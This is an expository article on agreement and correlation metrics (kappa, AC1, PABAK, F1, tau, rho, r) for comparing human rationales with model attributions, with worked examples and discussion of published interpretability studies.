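Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing data, any number of annotators and scales other than yes or no. For two complete sets of marks it is almost the same as pi. Menzner and Leidner show that the only difference is that alpha draws two marks from the pool without putting the first one back. The pool here contains 40 decisions, 20 from each side, so expected disagreement rises from 0.32 to 0.32 × 40/39, or about 0.328. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement metrics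 for language data, equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa, but this is wrong when the two sides choose different numbers of tokens. For the top 12, alpha is 0.19 and kappa is 0.29.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It fixes chance agreement at 0.50, the level expected if one side labeled every token by flipping a fair coin. PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to raw agreement.

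The chance term in Gwet's AC1 is less obvious, and Vach and Gerke (2023) retrace its derivation in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the others. Whenever at least one rater flips a coin, the two agree half the time. How often this happens is unknown, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), reasoning that an even split between yes and no may indicate guessing. In the running example this is 0.64, so the chance term is half of that, 0.32. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term cannot exceed 0.50, even if some raters answer completely at random.

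### Kappa is F1 with chance removed

Kappa is the chance-corrected version of F1, so it doesn't share the weakness of raw agreement, even though it is calculated from raw agreement, which counts the tokens that both sides leave out.

Suppose each side chooses k of n tokens and they share x. They disagree on the k − x tokens that only the human chose and on the k − x that only the model chose, so observed disagreement is 2(k − x)/n. The disagreement expected by chance is 2 × (k/n) × (1 − k/n). Kappa equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

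kappa = 1 − (1 − x/k) / (1 − k/n)

When both sides choose k tokens, F1 is x/k and the F1 of a random selection is k/n. Substituting these gives:

kappa = (F1 − random F1) / (1 − random F1)

In the running example this is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375, the same value as before. The identity also holds when the human and the model choose different numbers of tokens, provided the random F1 uses the expected overlap for those numbers. For example, the model's top 7 tokens have an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.25 for random selection, and both formulas give a kappa of 0.39.

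Kappa can therefore be calculated from F1, k and the number of marked tokens for a given text. Kappa is also 0 for both of the trivial explanations that distort the simpler scores: selecting no tokens, which has a raw agreement of 0.80, and selecting all 20, which has an F1 of 0.33. The top 4 and the top 12 tokens both have an F1 of 0.50, but their kappas are 0.375 and 0.29 respectively.

Some published scores fall considerably under this correction. On Brinner and Zarrieß's scientific abstracts, LIME had an F1 of 0.273 and random selection had 0.222, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.07 for LIME.

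Even after the correction, agreement on a single text can still be due to luck. About one in six random selections reaches a kappa of 0.375 or more, the same fraction that reaches an F1 of 0.50 or more.

### The prevalence paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two paradoxes of kappa, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) summarise. In the first, two raters agree on most items but kappa is low, because nearly all the items fall into one category. In the second, the categories are also uneven, and kappa is higher when the two raters' totals for each category differ than when they match.

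Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored 14 models that analyse satellite and map data. They agreed about 13 models on one attribute and all 14 on another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. It attributes these values to the inflated chance term and prefers AC1, which it says correctly reflects the high agreement.

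When two raters agree on 13 of 14 models, a kappa of zero means that one rater gave every model the same score. The agreement expected by chance is then also 13/14, so the numerator of kappa is zero. If the raters agree on all 14 and use only one score, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is undefined in that case, and reporting it as zero is only a convention.

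Defenders of kappa and alpha, including Krippendorff, reply that a low value is the correct result for such data. Both raters put thirteen of the models in the same category. Only one model seemed different to either rater, and the other rater disagreed. The sample therefore contains almost no information about whether these raters could recognise a difference. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) describes alpha as zero when observers cannot distinguish among units, or assign values as if drawing them at random. Vach and Gerke likewise say that the problems with kappa have been exaggerated, and that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the rate of agreement.

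Token selection makes the reply easier to accept. Below are three 20-token texts with the same raw agreement.

| Tokens each side chose | Shared | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The proportion of words that the human and the model share falls from 80% to 50% to zero down the table, and kappa falls with it. PABAK stays the same, while AC1 rises and is highest when they share no words. Kappa's fall seems paradoxical only if one looks at the raw agreement and ignores which words were chosen.

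The reply is less helpful to a researcher with 14 items and a kappa of zero, who still has to decide whether to trust the raters, because uninformative data and unreliable raters can both produce that zero. The sensible response is to collect items that vary, or at least to report that the sample could not show whether the raters were reliable. The same problem arises with rationales when an annotator marks no words in a text, or all of them. Kappa is then zero or undefined whichever words the model selected, so researchers have to state whether they dropped such texts.

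Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox disappears when k equals the number of marked tokens, because the model then selects as many tokens as the human. When the totals differ, the higher kappa may be justified. If the model in the running example selects all four marked tokens and four unmarked ones, raw agreement is still 0.80, but kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.55. Despite the unmarked tokens, the model now finds every word the human marked.

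Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. In the running example, agreement on negative decisions is 2 × 14 / (16 + 16) = 0.875. Agreement on positive decisions, which is the same measure as F1, is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.

### An experiment with known answers

Most arguments in this dispute have relied on invented tables and algebra. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) instead tested seven coefficients on real raters whose errors they could count.

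More than 300 people in 53 cities judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had drawn the bars, so they knew the right answers. They varied the number of answer categories (2, 4, 6 or 8), the difficulty (the longest bar was between one and eight pixels longer than the next), and the skew (whether the right answers were split 50–50, 75–25 or 99–1). From 9,950 pairs of judgements they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, four for every combination of conditions.

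Zhao and colleagues used agreements on the wrong bar to estimate how much agreement was due to guessing. Only the two longest bars were hard to tell apart, so two people who both guessed should agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the number of wrong agreements to get true chance agreement, and subtracted this from raw agreement to get true reliability.

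They then measured how well each coefficient predicted true reliability across the sessions. Directional r squared, the squared correlation with the correlation's original sign kept, is 1 for perfect prediction. The other column gives the average distance between the coefficient and true reliability.

| Coefficient | Directional r squared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Percent (raw) agreement | 0.841 | 0.130 |
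| AC1 | 0.721 | 0.093 |
| S (equal to PABAK for two categories) | 0.691 | 0.096 |
| Perreault and Leigh's I | 0.599 | 0.180 |
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 0.312 | 0.323 to 0.327 |

The oldest and most criticised measure predicted true reliability best, and the three most respected measures predicted it worst. Skew in the answers was a large part of the reason. True reliability stayed at about 0.55 whether the answers were split 50–50 or 99–1, but average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement was also too high, averaging 0.57 when the wrong agreements implied only 0.13.

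This is good evidence that people guess when a task is hard, not because one answer is rare. True chance agreement rose from 0.02 in the easiest sessions to 0.38 in the hardest, while kappa's estimate of it fell from 0.63 to 0.51. This matters for anyone using kappa to compare the skill of two groups of raters who worked on differently skewed material.

Percent agreement correlates highly with true reliability in this experiment partly because true reliability is percent agreement minus a quantity that averaged 0.13. The correlation therefore doesn't show that percent agreement is the best score for rationales and attributions. Vach and Gerke similarly object to the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a true value defined within the framework that produced AC1.

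The two camps also mean different things by reliability. Zhao and colleagues mean agreement that doesn't come from guessing, while Pittelkow and colleagues mean the ability to distinguish between the things one measures. In a 99–1 session, a hundred judgements include about one bar in the rare category, so a few mistakes on the other 99 are enough to outnumber it. The raters may be as good as ever, but their answers barely identify the rare bar. A kappa of 0.04 is therefore a fair description of how little their data distinguishes, though it is a poor estimate of how rarely they guessed.

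The whole task of a rationale is to pick out the few unusual items. A person who marks four words in twenty wants to know whether the model found those four. Percent agreement was the best predictor in the bar experiment, but it gives 0.80 to an explanation that marks no words at all, because that explanation matches the person on the other sixteen.

Zhao and colleagues concede that their study covers only visual judgements by pairs of raters. Their raters also did not know how often each answer would be right, and could give it as often as they liked. An attribution method that selects a top 4 can make only four selections.

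One part of the criticism does carry over, because kappa changes with prevalence, the share of tokens that are marked, even when a method treats individual tokens the same way. Suppose a method that selects tokens by a score threshold finds half of the marked tokens and wrongly selects an eighth of the unmarked ones. In the running example, that gives two hits, two false selections and a kappa of 0.375. In a 100-token text with four marked tokens, the same rates give two hits, twelve false selections and a kappa of 0.17. Differences in kappa between datasets with different prevalence are therefore poor evidence that a method works better on one kind of text than on another, and researchers who compare kappas across such datasets should also report the prevalence.

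### What unrelated selections score

Two unrelated selections should score about zero on a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. This is easy to check in the running example, where prevalence is 20% and unrelated selections have an average raw agreement of 0.68.

| Model's selection from 20 tokens | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4, two of them marked | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
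| Four tokens at random (average) | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Four tokens, none of them marked | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| No tokens | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 averages 0.53 for words picked at random. It is 0.41 for a selection that misses every word the human marked and 0.76 for selecting no words, which scores higher than the attribution that found half of the rationale.

Menzner and Leidner got the same figures by simulation. They generated annotators who assigned each label independently with a probability of 20%. Over 540 runs, AC1 averaged 0.529, PABAK averaged 0.359, and the coefficient with pi's chance term averaged −0.007. They stress that this is not a malfunction, because zero means something different under each model. PABAK is zero when agreement is no better than a coin flip for each token. But a coin flip would select about 10 of the 20 tokens, and no one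 proposes that as the baseline for an attribution that selects the top 4.

Vach and Gerke trace AC1's behavior to its chance term, 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*. In the running example, such raters would agree on 0.68 of the tokens and disagree on 0.32, and AC1 subtracts the 0.32. As marks become rarer, expected disagreement shrinks, so AC1 subtracts less just when chance agreement is most likely. In their example, two raters each answer yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those totals permit, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 is no substitute for kappa, but leave open whether it has another use.

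In AC1's favor, Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which it varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, an advantage when data are few and skewed. Agreement on absence can also be important, as when two engineers work through a checklist of possible aircraft defects and leave the same boxes empty, even if that is most of the list. In Menzner and Leidner's contrasting example, people disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck but agree that it shows no horse. Adding more absent animals to the list inflates their agreement without settling that disagreement.

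Annotators probably don't make a decision about every word they leave out of a rationale. Someone who highlights "extraordinarily horrendous" is unlikely to have considered and rejected each "the" and "of" in the review. If the instructions did require a decision about every word, shared omissions would deserve more weight, but a score that gives 0.76 to an empty selection would still be a strange way to add that weight.

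Menzner and Leidner also warn that readers can easily misread a coefficient if they don't know the lowest value it could have taken. In their example, three annotators assigned labels from a list of 31 types of bias to four news sentences. AC1 was 0.90, but the annotators used the labels so rarely that it could not have been lower than 0.83. The coefficient with pi's chance term was 0.23, with a minimum of −0.34. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 labels, and removing those labels lowered AC1 to 0.65 but left the other coefficient unchanged.

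Kappa is slightly less stable for tokens because all the tokens in a text share one chance term. Adding to the running example five commas that neither side chooses raises kappa from 0.375 to 0.40, PABAK from 0.60 to 0.68 and AC1 from 0.71 to 0.78. Kappa changes least, but every method in a comparison still needs to follow the same punctuation rule.

Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before looking at the results and treating the others as checks on how much the chance model matters. They explicitly warn against picking a coefficient because it gave the most favourable value.

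### Top-k selection as a quota

The deepest objection to kappa and related coefficients is that they assume raters behave in a bizarre way. Zhao, Liu and Deng (2016), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, analysed 22 coefficients to find how raters would have to behave for each to be correct. The 2022 experiment describes the simplest case for the chance-corrected coefficients, with two equally common categories. Each rater draws a marble from an urn holding equal numbers of two colours. If the colours match, both raters answer at random. They look at the item and answer honestly only if the colours differ. Real raters try to answer honestly every time and guess only when they cannot tell.

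In *When to use Scott's π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, Zhao (2011) argues that pi and alpha are appropriate only if coders first set a quota for each category and then code by chance as much as they can. Since coders rarely do either, Zhao concludes that researchers should rarely use pi or alpha.

A quota is absurd for people sorting news articles or X-rays, since a radiologist does not decide in advance to find a tumour in exactly 20 scans out of 100. Top-k selection, however, does impose a quota. An attribution method with k set to 4 selects four tokens from every text, however many words affected the model's prediction. If k equals the number of tokens the human marked, both totals are fixed before the two sets are compared, and only the choice of tokens can vary. Zhao does not discuss attributions, but it can be inferred that the objection to pi and alpha loses much of its force in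 this case, because the quota condition that makes them unsuitable for most human coding holds by construction.

The objection keeps some of its force because the other condition still fails: an attribution method does not select words by chance as much as it can. On this argument, kappa is still usable because its chance term can serve as a reference point instead of a description of how the matches arose. In the running example, 0.68 is the average raw agreement of an attribution that selects four tokens without regard to the human's reasons, not necessarily the share of tokens that matched by luck. Kappa places the real attribution between that reference and a perfect match. The reference can be calculated exactly for a top 4, whereas finding out how often raters guessed in bar-length judgements takes an experiment.

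The argument is strongest when k matches the human count. If the model's quota differs from the number of words the human marks, Cohen's kappa is still suitable, because it keeps the two shares separate and random selections still average zero. They do not average zero with pi, where random selections of 12 tokens in the running example average −0.17. For local peaks and thresholds, the attribution scores determine the number of selected tokens instead of a preset quota, so the objection is stronger. Kappa then compares the attribution with a random selection of the same size.

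Pooling token counts across texts before correcting for chance can also inflate kappa. Suppose one 20-token text has ten marked tokens, another has two, and k matches the human count in each. A random ranking shares an average of 5 tokens with the human in the first text and 0.2 in the second, so its average kappa is zero when calculated text by text. If researchers add the counts together first, the human and the ranking have each selected 12 of 40 tokens and share 5.2, which gives a kappa of 0.19. The pooled kappa is above zero only because k is larger in the text where the human marked more tokens. Averaging the kappas of individual texts avoids this problem.

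### When the correction stops mattering

Calculating kappa requires knowing how many items neither side chose, and this number is sometimes unknown. For example, two internet searches may return overlapping sets of documents without showing how many documents both missed. A similar problem arises when two people mark passages in a text, because there is no natural count of the passages they could have marked but didn't. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of items that neither side chose grows, so F1 can stand in for kappa when that number is large but unknown.

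Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows this with a table in which two raters agree on 227 positive items and 192 negative ones, and disagree on 81. F1 is 0.849 and kappa is 0.675. Evans then raises the number of negative agreements in steps to almost 40,000, and kappa climbs towards 0.849 while F1 stays the same.

Tokens are countable, so for rationales the result is mainly useful for showing when the correction matters. In the running example, the human rationale and the model attribution each select four tokens and share two. Here is that overlap in texts of different lengths.

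| Text length | F1 | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 20 tokens | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 50 tokens | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 200 tokens | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At 200 tokens, kappa is 0.49 and F1 is 0.50, so it doesn't matter which one is reported. At 10 tokens, F1 doesn't show that chance explains most of the overlap. The correction matters most for sentence-length data such as e-SNLI, where about a fifth of the tokens are marked. The effect depends on prevalence, the share of tokens marked, rather than on length itself. If people marked 40 of the 200 tokens, random F1 would be back at 0.20.

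PABAK and AC1 instead approach 1, because raw agreement approaches 1. In the 200-token text, AC1 is 0.96 even when the four tokens with the highest attributions include none of the marked words.

### Why verbal labels do not transfer

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words, usually on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: up to 0.20 is slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but offered them as a useful guide.

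On this scale, the running example shows fair agreement by kappa, moderate agreement by PABAK and substantial agreement by AC1, although all three are calculated from the same word selections. Random selections show fair agreement by PABAK and moderate agreement by AC1. Lengthening the text to 200 tokens raises kappa from fair to moderate without changing which words the human and the model chose.

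Landis and Koch wrote their scale for kappa, and Vach and Gerke say that no one should apply it to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives doctors the same warning. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that locate events in videos, still applies the scale to AC1. A second annotator checked its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable", and it describes the resulting AC1 values of 0.78 to 0.95 as substantial to near-perfect by Landis and Koch's guidelines. In its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If each decision was a simple yes or no, these figures imply a Scott's pi of only about 0.2, at the border between slight and fair. The decisions may well have been sound, since almost everything was acceptable, but the annotators showed little ability to agree on which items were unacceptable.

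Krippendorff sets a different standard, asking for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one reader accepts a kappa of 0.81 as almost perfect and another accepts an alpha of 0.79, from a different study, only tentatively. Their verdicts may differ only because of the coefficients and scales used.

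F1 has no such scale. James observes that overlap scores depend too much on the task for fixed labels to make sense, and suggests comparing them only with other scores on the same task. Because kappa is linked to F1, this advice also applies to kappa when one side is an attribution. In a text with a fifth of its tokens marked, a kappa of 0.375 means that the model's top words were three eighths of the way from random selection to a perfect match. Calling that "fair" is less precise and suggests a standard that no one has established for rationales.

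## Rank and linear correlation when most words score near zero

F1 and kappa compare two sets of tokens, so they discard the order in which an attribution ranks them. A correlation coefficient compares two full lists of scores and needs no cutoff k. Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and Pearson's r are the three common coefficients, and all range from −1 to 1 and average 0 for unrelated lists. Most of the debate about them concerns agreement between two attributions, which both score every token. Human rationales create a further problem because they only divide tokens into marked and unmarked.

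### What each coefficient counts

Tau compares two attributions one pair of tokens at a time. A pair is concordant if both attributions put the two tokens in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. A text of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 tokens. The simplest version of tau is:

tau-a = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

If an attribution gives two tokens the same score, that pair is neither concordant nor discordant, but it still counts in the denominator of tau-a. Tau-b makes some allowance for ties by using a smaller denominator:

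tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs untied in list 1 × pairs untied in list 2)

The two versions are equal when there are no ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a study of how to evaluate machine-translation metrics, list six existing versions of tau that differ mainly in their handling of ties. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" should therefore specify the version. (SciPy, a widely used software library, computes tau-b by default.)

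Pearson's r is the covariance of the two lists of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 only if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, and tied tokens share the average of their ranks.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of lessons with outcomes such as expert scores, computes tau by multiplying two numbers for every pair of items and summing the products. Rho and r can be computed the same way. The three coefficients differ only in which numbers are multiplied for each pair, before the total is scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

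| Coefficient | Contribution of a pair of tokens |
|---|---|
| tau | +1 for the same order, −1 for opposite orders |
| rho | The gap in rank on one side times the gap in rank on the other |
| r | The gap in score on one side times the gap in score on the other |

Kendall's tau gives a pair of words that both score near zero as much weight as a pair that includes the most important word in the text, while pairs with almost equal scores contribute almost nothing to Pearson's r.

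### Six unimportant words in reverse order

Jukić and colleagues invented a seven-word film review, and scores for it from two imaginary attribution methods, to show how much Kendall's tau and Pearson's r can differ.

| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

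Tau is −0.43 for these methods, even though most people would say they agree that "great" explains the positive label and nothing else matters much. Seven words form 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant, and the other 15 are discordant because the methods rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders, so tau is (6 − 15) / 21. Rho is also negative, at −0.25.

Pearson's r is 0.99. The six pairs that include "great" have score gaps of about 0.95 in method A and 0.77 in method B, and the products of each pair's two gaps add up to 4.43. The 15 reversed pairs make up 71% of the pairs in tau, but their gaps are at most 0.05, so they subtract only 0.01 and have almost no influence on r.

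An exact reversal is unlikely in practice, but a random order of the unimportant words also keeps tau low. If two attributions share the top word and rank all the others at random, tau averages 2/n, which is 0.29 for seven words and 0.10 for twenty. If, in a 20-word text, they rank the same four words at the top in the same order and the other 16 at random, tau averages only 0.37.

### When one value determines r

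The property that makes r insensitive to the tail also makes it depend heavily on a few large scores. Suppose that, in a seven-word sentence, one method puts all its weight on "great" and another puts all its weight on "movie". Then r is −1/6, or about −0.17. For n words it is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.05 for 20 words, so complete disagreement about the one word that matters gives an r close to zero, as if the scores were unrelated. If both methods choose the same word, r is 1.

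A large value that both methods share can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the two methods also score a marker for the start of the text, and each gives it five times the weight of its chosen word. With this eighth token included, r jumps from −0.17 to 0.95, although the methods still disagree about which word matters. Deutsch and colleagues give a similar example in which adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores brings r to 0.99, while tau is 0.82. This matters in practice because language models often direct a lot of attention to the first token. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) removes that attention before comparing two models, since it can dominate the comparison without reflecting how words relate to each other. The paper uses a divergence measure, but the precaution applies equally to r.

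Two methods can also rank every word identically and have a fairly low r if one puts more of its total score on a few words than the other does. For example, if one method scores seven words from 1 to 7 and another scores the same words 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million, tau is 1 but r is 0.66.

### The low correlations that began the debate

Tau became the usual measure after Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used it to test whether attention weights show which words a model relies on. They trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, on classification, question answering and natural language inference. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in the model's output when they left out a word. Across datasets and labels, the mean tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients,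 and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and the effect of leaving out words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could add noise to tau and lower it. They replied that this noise should lower tau in every comparison, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the mean tau between attention and gradients was also much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

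This is a good reply to the suggestion that low correlations were nothing but noise, but it depends on low-scoring words adding about the same amount of noise to every comparison. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may order even the unimportant words in similar ways for reasons that do not apply to attention. The reply is also little help in interpreting the size of the correlations. In one dataset of film-review sentences, which average 19 tokens, mean tau was about 0.39. Two attributions that match perfectly on the top four of 19 tokens and order the rest at random would also average 0.39. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention and the other measures might agree strongly on the top words only.

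For full-length film reviews, which averaged 179 tokens, mean tau was 0.37. Two attributions would have to match on about the top 37 words, not just the top four, to reach that figure if they ranked the remaining words at random. Almost all the correlations for full reviews were statistically significant, compared with under 60% for single sentences, although the average tau was nearly the same. Unrelated rankings typically produce a tau within about 0.17 of zero for 19 tokens and 0.05 for 179, so significance here mostly reflects text length.

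*A Song of (Dis)agreement* extended the comparison to newer attribution methods and to DistilBERT. The heatmaps for its film-review sentence look similar, and all the methods except Integrated Gradients highlighted the word "technically", but the mean tau is 0.01. In a sentence of n words, sharing the top word adds only 2/n to the average tau.

The paper's wider results are harder to attribute to the tail. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate the same SHAP values, yet on DistilBERT their mean tau was between 0.04 and 0.18 across the five datasets. On a recurrent network, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, had a mean tau of 0.87 for film-review sentences. Long tails therefore do not always make tau low, and at least part of the difference between the two models is likely to be real. The paper recommends that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention-based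 explanations. Its main reason, which would apply to any coefficient, is that no one knows which ranking is right, so agreement with another method proves little.

### Does a higher correlation mean a better measure?

Jukić and colleagues instead proposed to keep measuring agreement but replace tau with r. They compared four methods (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the two versions of SHAP) on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT. They found that r was higher than tau wherever the methods did not agree perfectly. They took this as a sign that tau was penalising trivial differences among words of similar importance, and concluded that r gives a better estimate of agreement.

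Higher values don't show that a measure is better. The square root of tau is higher than tau whenever tau is between 0 and 1, but it doesn't measure agreement any better. Tau and r also use different scales, even when the data have no long tail. For data that follow a bivariate normal (bell-shaped) distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), so an r of 0.50 corresponds to a tau of 0.33. The last column of this table applies that conversion to the average r that Jukić and colleagues found.

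| Model and dataset | Average tau | Average r | Tau expected from r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, subjective or objective sentences | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, film-review sentences | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Recurrent, questions | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Recurrent, full film reviews | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT, subjective or objective sentences | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, film-review sentences | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
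| DistilBERT, questions | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| DistilBERT, full film reviews | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The conversion is rough because attributions are not normally distributed and these figures are averages, but it accounts for most of the gap. On the recurrent network, tau is higher than expected for three of the four datasets. On DistilBERT it is 0.02 to 0.05 lower than expected, so tail noise may depress tau there, but not by much.

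This also helps reconcile the findings of Jukić and colleagues with *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, which notes that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results to tau. On DistilBERT, a tau of 0.18 and an r of 0.35 both indicate weak agreement.

The choice of coefficient can still reverse a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues also trained their models with a penalty called conicity, which discourages a network from representing all the words in a text almost identically. For full film reviews on the recurrent network, the penalty raised average tau from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered r from 0.72 to 0.64. For subjective and objective sentences, it lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.48 but raised r from 0.66 to 0.70. Researchers would need attributions whose true agreement they knew to decide which coefficient is right, much as the bar-length experiment provided for kappa.

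The seven-word example is the better argument for r. If a heatmap reader cares how much weight each word has, and not whether "old" outranks "is", a measure that depends on score gaps is suitable. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) makes a similar point about people's ratings of words, where the difference between 1.01 and 1.02 means nothing psychologically but can still change a word's rank.

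Since each coefficient fails where the other works, reporting both is more informative than choosing one. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends this for comparing language models' word ratings with human ones, and explains how to interpret a gap. If r is higher than rho, the correlation depends largely on words at the extremes of the scale. If rho is higher, the agreement lies mainly in the middle, with some extreme words out of line. (For tau and r, one should first allow for the difference in scale.)

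### Correlation between attributions of language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can use open language models to explain closed ones. They removed one sentence at a time from a yes-or-no question and its passage, and recorded how each model's preference between the two answers changed. They correlated these attributions between 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The median r² was 0.45 for attributions and 0.72 for predictions, so models often agreed on the answer while relying on different sentences.

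Chlenski and colleagues use Pearson correlation because two models' attributions should be proportional if one model's internal representations are a linear transformation of the other's and the transformation preserves how each model reads out its answer. They report r², so a value of 0.45 corresponds to an r of either 0.67 or −0.67, and two models with exactly opposed attributions would have an r² of 1.

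*XU-RS* (2026) uses rank correlation only where there is no long tail of near-zero scores. To check whether repeated attributions for a Llama model agree, it adds up the token scores within six sections of a multiple-choice prompt: the question, the four options and the final answer prefix. The median rho between rankings of these sections must be at least 0.90. With six sections, one swap of neighbours gives a rho of 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89, so the requirement is strict but easy to understand. For individual tokens, the paper requires the top 20 to overlap by at least 0.75 on average.

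Correlating only the top-ranked features also avoids the tail, but it changes what the coefficient means. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares the patient features that a language model ranks highest with those that SHAP ranks highest for a conventional classifier. The two lists may contain different features, so the paper assigns rank K + 1 to every feature missing from a list of K. The disagreement score is one minus tau.

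Suppose K is 5 and the lists have no feature in common. Each of the 25 pairs with one feature from each list is discordant, because each list ranks its own features first. Each list also has 10 tied pairs, which leaves 35 of its 45 pairs untied, so tau-b is −25/35 = −0.71. The disagreement score is then 1.71 on a scale where 2 means a perfectly reversed order. But neither list reverses the other, so a tau near −0.7 doesn't mean the same here as it does for two full rankings.

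*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that score training documents by their influence on a model's output. It keeps the full rankings and reports rho, tau and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

### The ceiling for yes-or-no marks

Tau and rho cannot reach 1 when they compare a human rationale with an attribution that gives every token a different score, because the rationale contains many ties. The person in the running example marked 4 tokens and left 16 unmarked, which ranks every marked token above every unmarked one but does not order the tokens within either group. Only 4 × 16 = 64 of the 190 pairs are untied in the rationale.

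A perfect attribution ranks the four marked tokens at the top, so all 64 pairs are concordant. Its tau-b is:

64 / √(64 × 190) = √(64 / 190) = 0.58

For rho, the four marked tokens share an average rank of 2.5 and the other 16 share an average rank of 12.5. The correlation of these shared ranks with the attribution's ranks of 1 to 20 is 0.69. In general, if a person marks m of n tokens, the ceilings are:

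highest tau-b = √(2m(n − m) / (n(n − 1))) ≈ √(2p(1 − p))

highest rho = √(3m(n − m) / (n² − 1)) ≈ √(3p(1 − p))

Here p is prevalence, or m/n. The ceilings are highest when a person marks exactly half the tokens, but even then they are only about 0.71 and 0.87 for a long text. They fall quickly as marks become rarer.

| Tokens marked | Prevalence | Highest tau-b | Highest rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
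| 4 of 20 | 20% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 50 | 8% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A tau-b of 0.20 is therefore a flawless result in the longest text and a poor one in the shortest. Readers who treat 0.20 as a weak correlation, as is usual, will underrate attributions for long texts.

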